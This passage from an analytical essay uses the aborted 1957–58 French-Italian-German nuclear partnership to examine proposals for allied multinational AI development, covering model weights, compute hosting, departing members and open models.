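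In *Exporting the Bomb* (2009), Kroenig also found that states are more likely to give this kind of help when they share an enemy with the recipient, and less likely when they depend heavily on a superpower. F-I-G's members shared an enemy and depended on the United States, so the two findings lead to opposite predictions. De Gaulle fits the second finding badly, because he wanted to be less dependent on Washington but was stricter about sharing than his predecessors. Soutou describes a simpler pattern, in which France became more committed to non-proliferation as its own arsenal advanced, which would have given it less reason to share.

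Matthew Fuhrmann made the broader and more controversial claim that countries receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to start weapons programmes. For *Spreading Temptation* (2009), he collected more than 2,000 agreements on peaceful nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000, and found that the link was stronger when the recipient later faced a serious threat. He argues that reactors and trained staff make a weapons programme cheaper and give leaders more confidence that it will work. In a published exchange the following year, Kroenig objected that the danger came from sensitive transfers rather than civilian cooperation in general.

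West Germany and Italy do not support Fuhrmann's argument. Both had civilian nuclear agreements with the United States and faced the Soviet army, yet neither built a bomb. Two exceptions cannot refute a statistical tendency, but they suggest that a strong alliance can outweigh a strong temptation to use nuclear technology for weapons.

Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) comes closest to the containment claim. Miller found that countries with nuclear energy programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire the bomb. Such programmes add to a country's technical ability, but he argues that they also make a secret weapons effort easier to detect and give the country more to lose from sanctions. F-I-G would have lacked most of this protection, because its nuclear part was secret and outside international inspection, and the people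 best placed to notice a partner's weapons work were helping with it.

Other scholars doubt that foreign help is as useful as suppliers and their critics assume. Alexander Montgomery argued in *Stop Helping Me* (2013) that it can even slow a weapons programme, because much of the necessary skill comes from practice and is hard to pass on through equipment or drawings. His argument supports the guess that Italy would have achieved little with its 60 kilograms, but West Germany was far better prepared.

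Only ten countries have built nuclear weapons, so treating one or two cases differently can change the results of this research. Mark Bell tested the usual statistical explanations in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (2016) and found that most of them predicted poorly when applied to cases outside the data that had produced them. Kroenig's finding about sensitive help is plausible partly because the mechanism is direct, but it is not a sound basis for calculating the odds that F-I-G would have led to a German or Italian bomb.

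One cancelled project is not enough to estimate those odds either. F-I-G shows that allies may agree to pool work on weapon-grade uranium even when one of them has promised not to make nuclear weapons, and that the founder can quite easily stop such a project before it delivers anything. But no partner obtained the uranium, so F-I-G does not show what a partner would do with it, which is where the two claims disagree most.

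West Germany later joined an enrichment project that succeeded. In March 1970 it signed a treaty with Britain and the Netherlands at Almelo to enrich uranium by centrifuge for power stations, and their company, Urenco, still does so. West Germany obtained much of what F-I-G had promised from this second three-country project, though for civilian use and under inspection. It has had what Lahti calls a latent capability to produce weapons, but neither it nor the Netherlands has used the technology to make a bomb. Pakistan did so after Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working for a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs home in the mid-1970s.

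## What does the case suggest about AI projects shared among allies?

Researchers have recently proposed that allied countries pool the development of advanced AI, for reasons that resemble those of 1957. A few American companies make most of the leading systems, known as frontier models. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. Training a model costs the same however many people in a country will use it, so countries without a frontier developer, often called middle powers, have a reason to share the cost.

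America's allies also have a reason to doubt that the United States will keep supplying them with AI. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, an American developer, to cut off all foreign access to its most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. Winter-Levy and colleagues (2026) report in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* that the order came less than two weeks after Anthropic announced access to Mythos for fifteen partner countries. The government later lifted the order. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) thinks the government was worried about cybersecurity at home and hardly considered its allies. He concludes that "no ally can truly rely on American frontier AI". French leaders reached a similar conclusion about American protection after Suez.

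The researchers mostly look to civilian precedents: CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva; Airbus, the aircraft maker; and Intelsat, which ran a worldwide satellite network. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) draws on nuclear history, but on its inspectors and treaties. Any lesson from F-I-G for shared AI projects is therefore inferred from the events of 1957–58, not taken from the proposals.

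### Three plans

The plans differ most in how they treat a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained system. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) gives the most specific rules and includes a draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

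*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a European institution for trustworthy AI, which would cost €30–35 billion over the first three years. Leicht thinks competing with the American companies would cost far more, about $500 billion over four years. He offers his plan both to readers who want to carry it out and to those who will conclude from it that nobody could.

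| | Forethought: Intelsat for AGI | Petropoulos and colleagues: CERN for AI | Leicht: the Moonshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | The United States, with 52 per cent of the votes, and eight other founders; more may buy in | EU and neighbouring states, with Britain, Switzerland and Canada; full and partial members | The EU, Canada and Australia at first |
| Weights | Each founder holds one part of an encrypted copy | Open release at first, then licences, then use only through the institution as risks grow | The member states own the laboratory that trains the models |
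| Computing hardware | Half in the United States, half in other founding countries | A central site and several hubs | Several host countries |
| Staff | Employees of one or more contracted companies | In-house teams and partner institutions | About 3,000 technical staff, largely from frontier companies |
| Leaving | No rule in the draft treaty | Expulsion for serious breaches, such as passing on technology | Members that leave early lose much of what they put in |

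Abecassis and colleagues come closest to claiming that a shared project makes national ones unnecessary. They expect "national champions" to stay behind the frontier while each country pays for much the same infrastructure, and they call a multinational partnership the only viable path. This cost argument has the same weakness as the one for F-I-G. A country that cannot afford to start a project alone may be able to afford to continue it alone once others have helped pay for the start.

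Forethought's plan relies on members agreeing to stop training frontier models outside the project, not on cost. Leicht proposes buying out roughly half of the middle powers' AI companies for about $25 billion and absorbing their best teams, including those at Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada. CERN for AI is meant to do nearly the opposite, supplying Europe's companies with models and trained people.

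### Uranium and weights

France could have delivered enriched uranium in instalments and stopped after any of them, so its leverage over its partners would have weakened gradually. Inspectors can also weigh uranium, and a bomb uses it up. In a shared AI project, a partner that receives the model's weights has the whole product after one delivery. It can run the model as often as its chips allow and make more copies without depriving the project's founder of anything, and the founder might not notice. The founder would therefore lose most of its leverage when it first handed over the weights.

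An AI model's weights lose value faster than uranium. Weapon-grade uranium from 1967 would still be usable today, whereas newer models can overtake an AI model within a year. A member that left the project would keep a model that was going out of date, so it might stay to get the next one. France would have had no such hold over a partner that already had enough uranium for a bomb. But an old model that can help someone attack a computer network keeps that ability, even if the defenders have better tools by then.

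Forethought's split copy is meant to make control of the weights more like control of a weapon under a dual key, one of the arrangements Soutou thinks F-I-G might have adopted. No founder could use its part alone, and two thirds of the founders (six out of nine) would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the whole. But a data centre generally needs the weights in usable form to run the model. Forethought recognises that the United States might seize the data centres after creating AGI, and proposes kill switches to guard against this.

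CERN for AI, by Petropoulos and colleagues, would give out more copies of its models. It would openly release those considered safe enough and license riskier ones to qualified companies in return for funding. If a country left, its companies would probably keep their copies unless the licences required them to give the copies up and someone could enforce that. A commentary in the Dhaka Courier goes further and proposes an "Airbus for AI" that would train open-source models, which non-members could use on the same terms as the governments that had paid for them.

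### Who hosts the computers

An enrichment plant and a data centre stay where they are when a partnership ends. If the plant had already existed when the partnership ended in June 1958, France would have kept it, however much West Germany and Italy had paid. The host of a shared data centre would have the same advantage, since it controls the site and the electricity.

Governments can divide computing hardware more easily than a gaseous diffusion plant, which is one long chain. A third of the plant would yield only weakly enriched uranium. Leicht's project would need about three million of the most advanced chips, and a third of those could support a substantial national programme. Abecassis and colleagues suggest a few core facilities with some distributed computing, although they expect concentrated hardware to still perform slightly better.

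Spreading the hardware would keep any one host from ending the project as France ended the nuclear part of F-I-G. But it would also leave every host with a useful data centre if the project broke up. A project cannot easily avoid both problems, so its founders would have to decide which worried them more.

An outside government might also be able to stop the work. France built an enrichment plant without American technology, but a middle-power AI project would depend on American chips for years. Leicht expects the US government to consider blocking their sale. He suggests that the members respond by threatening to withhold things American chipmakers need, such as the European machines that print the finest circuits. He calls this a highly risky bet, because it would use up some of the strongest leverage these countries have.

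### The people who go home

Petropoulos and colleagues count it as a benefit that scientists and engineers would take new techniques back to their home institutions. West Germany could have gained from F-I-G in the same way.

Leicht wants the project to acquire methods from the start by hiring people from the American companies, which he describes as "basically somewhat legal industrial espionage", although he warns that the companies are dividing up their work so that each employee knows less. If a project can acquire methods through hiring, its members can later take them away by the same route. Abecassis and colleagues note that frontier developers rely on trade secrets more than patents, so returning staff would take much of the important knowledge with them.

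Engineers can do little without hardware in either nuclear work or AI, but AI hardware takes less time to build. France needed almost nine years after the April protocol to produce weapon-grade uranium at Pierrelatte. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht said 18 to 24 months was a realistic time to build a large data centre. A partner that left a shared AI project could therefore use its experience much sooner than West Germany could have, if it had money and access to chips.

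Intelsat offers some evidence of what members do with shared knowledge. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), in the early 1960s European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology. They joined in 1964 and got free access to the organisation's inventions and technical data. The first agreements ruled out separate regional systems, but the permanent ones, in force from 1973, allowed them under a set procedure. Intelsat faced competition from domestic systems in the 1970s and from regional ones, including Europe's Eutelsat, in the 1980s.

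This looks more like a way to build national capability than to prevent it. Still, Intelsat held a near-monopoly on international communications satellites for over a decade, and its members might have learned to build their own without it. Forethought uses Intelsat mainly to show that a joint project can work. A reader commenting online on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* raised the more awkward point that it would be hard, perhaps impossible, for a multilateral project to keep the technology from spreading.

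### What anyone can already download

AI capability also spreads without shared projects, because some developers publish their models' weights. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, estimated in May 2026 that the best openly released models were about four months behind the best closed ones. Estimates vary a good deal. In 2025, Abecassis and colleagues gave a lag of three months for certain capabilities, but more than six months in a table comparing the middle powers' options. Leicht suggested in the interview that a closed developer's real lead might be nearer twelve months.

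If open models stay around four months behind the frontier, a shared project adds little to what a member could get alone. A country that left with the weights would be only a few months ahead of the public, and a country outside the project could start from a free model. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* makes the related point that competitive open models could lower the stakes of the frontier race for many countries.

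Free AI models could weaken the civilian case for a joint project, as cheap American uranium did for Euratom's enrichment plant. They could satisfy most commercial users. The project would then be left with users who need guaranteed supply or want to do things the free models' licences forbid. The licence for Llama, Meta's family of openly released models, prohibits most military uses, as Abecassis and colleagues point out. So the middle powers that still wanted a shared project might be the ones most interested in defence, which would make it more like F-I-G than one would expect from the civilian projects it is modelled on.

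Free models may not stay so close to the frontier. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to press developers to stop releasing weights once the models become dangerous enough. Leicht adds that a developer who keeps up by studying the leaders' models depends on access that the leaders could restrict. If the lag grew to a year or two, a shared project would offer its members much more, but a departing member would also take something much more valuable with it.

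Published weights also come without the data centre, most of the training data or the experience of failed attempts, so a country that downloads them still depends on someone else for the next model. Mistral and Cohere already give France and Canada some of that experience, though Leicht judges that neither company has come close to the frontier. A shared project would add most to a member's capability by teaching its people to train the next model. The gain would be larger for countries with no developer of their own, if they could keep those people.

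### What the founders should settle first

The ministers of 1957 left open who would control any warheads. Abecassis and colleagues would similarly let the founding members decide later whether to license the models, run them centrally or release them openly. That is reasonable in a short proposal, but the founders should settle the question before they train anything, because once a model exists, governments that want to keep it secret and those that want to use it will have much more to argue about.

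Allies sharing an AI project also need to agree on what a departing member keeps. Forethought's draft treaty covers votes, profits and data centres but not withdrawal. Leicht would make leaving expensive by having members commit most of the resources in a form they could not take back. This would probably have kept Italy in F-I-G only until its money ran out. It also would not stop a departing member from keeping its engineers and any model weights it already held. A rule that gave departing members only older models might work better, since those lose value quickly.

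West Germany's 1954 promise applied only to its own territory, and Forethought's draft treaty may have a similar gap. The treaty would require members to get approval before training a model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, a threshold that the organisation could change. It does not specify whether a member could pay for a larger training run in another country, or whether its companies could carry one out there. The 1954 declaration is a reason to add a sentence covering both cases.

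The founders should also ask whether one government could end the project, as France did under de Gaulle in 1958. Under Forethought's plan, the United States could decide ordinary matters alone and block any major decision, which would need two thirds of the votes. Spending is not on the draft treaty's list of major decisions, so an American government that lost interest could presumably cut off the money. The proposal also gives all the founding members' leaders access to the kill switches but doesn't specify whether they must act together. If each could act alone, any of the nine governments could end the project.

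It may be desirable for several governments to be able to stop a shared AI project, and people who fear an unsafe AI system more than a failed project would want this. But if each member had a permanent right to stop the work, it could also threaten to use that right in unrelated disputes.

### Building it or threatening to build it

Some proposals value a joint project partly as a threat, as the more cautious French officials valued F-I-G. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* favours a partnership led by the United States, but suggests that "a joint project without the US" might be a credible alternative for allies left out of an American project. Forethought lists the threat of an "Airbus for AGI" as one way to persuade the United States to share control.

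Such a threat can succeed for one member and ruin the project for the others. By 1959 West Germany and Italy could turn to American weapons, and neither did much to revive the French plan. Leicht fears the same could happen in AI. He asks whether Britain, for example, would refuse an American offer of large data centres and an exemption from export controls. He leaves Britain, Japan and South Korea out of his initial coalition because he doubts they would reliably join.

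A threat can also turn into a real project, as the April protocol suggests. Governments that begin an AI project to bargain will hire staff and buy chips, and the people they hire will have their own reasons to continue.

### How far the comparison holds

F-I-G is a single case that ended before any delivery, so it can suggest questions for an AI project but cannot answer them.

The legal position is also very different, because no middle power has made a promise about frontier AI comparable to West Germany's in 1954. France, Germany and Canada can already support national developers openly, so a shared project would give them money, hardware and experience, but no new legal freedom. A treaty like Forethought's would create such a promise, which members might then try to get round.

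AI also has far more uses than enriched uranium. Forethought prefers Intelsat to the wartime bomb project as a model because it expects people to use AGI mainly for commercial purposes. Wide commercial use is a good reason not to treat every shared AI model as a weapon, but it makes containment harder, because companies and public services in every member country would need access. The nuclear comparison is stronger in what Winter-Levy and colleagues call a "Chokepoint World", where progress is fast, the best models are far ahead of the free ones, and security agencies restrict access to the best models because of their military and cyber capabilities.

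Three ministers also could not arrange a $500 billion AI project largely among themselves, as they did with F-I-G. It would need the open support of parliaments and finance ministries. Political interest is growing. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports that Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, called that autumn for coalitions of like-minded countries to build and govern the technology. But Leicht told 80,000 Hours that probably no treasury would now happily pay its share of his project.
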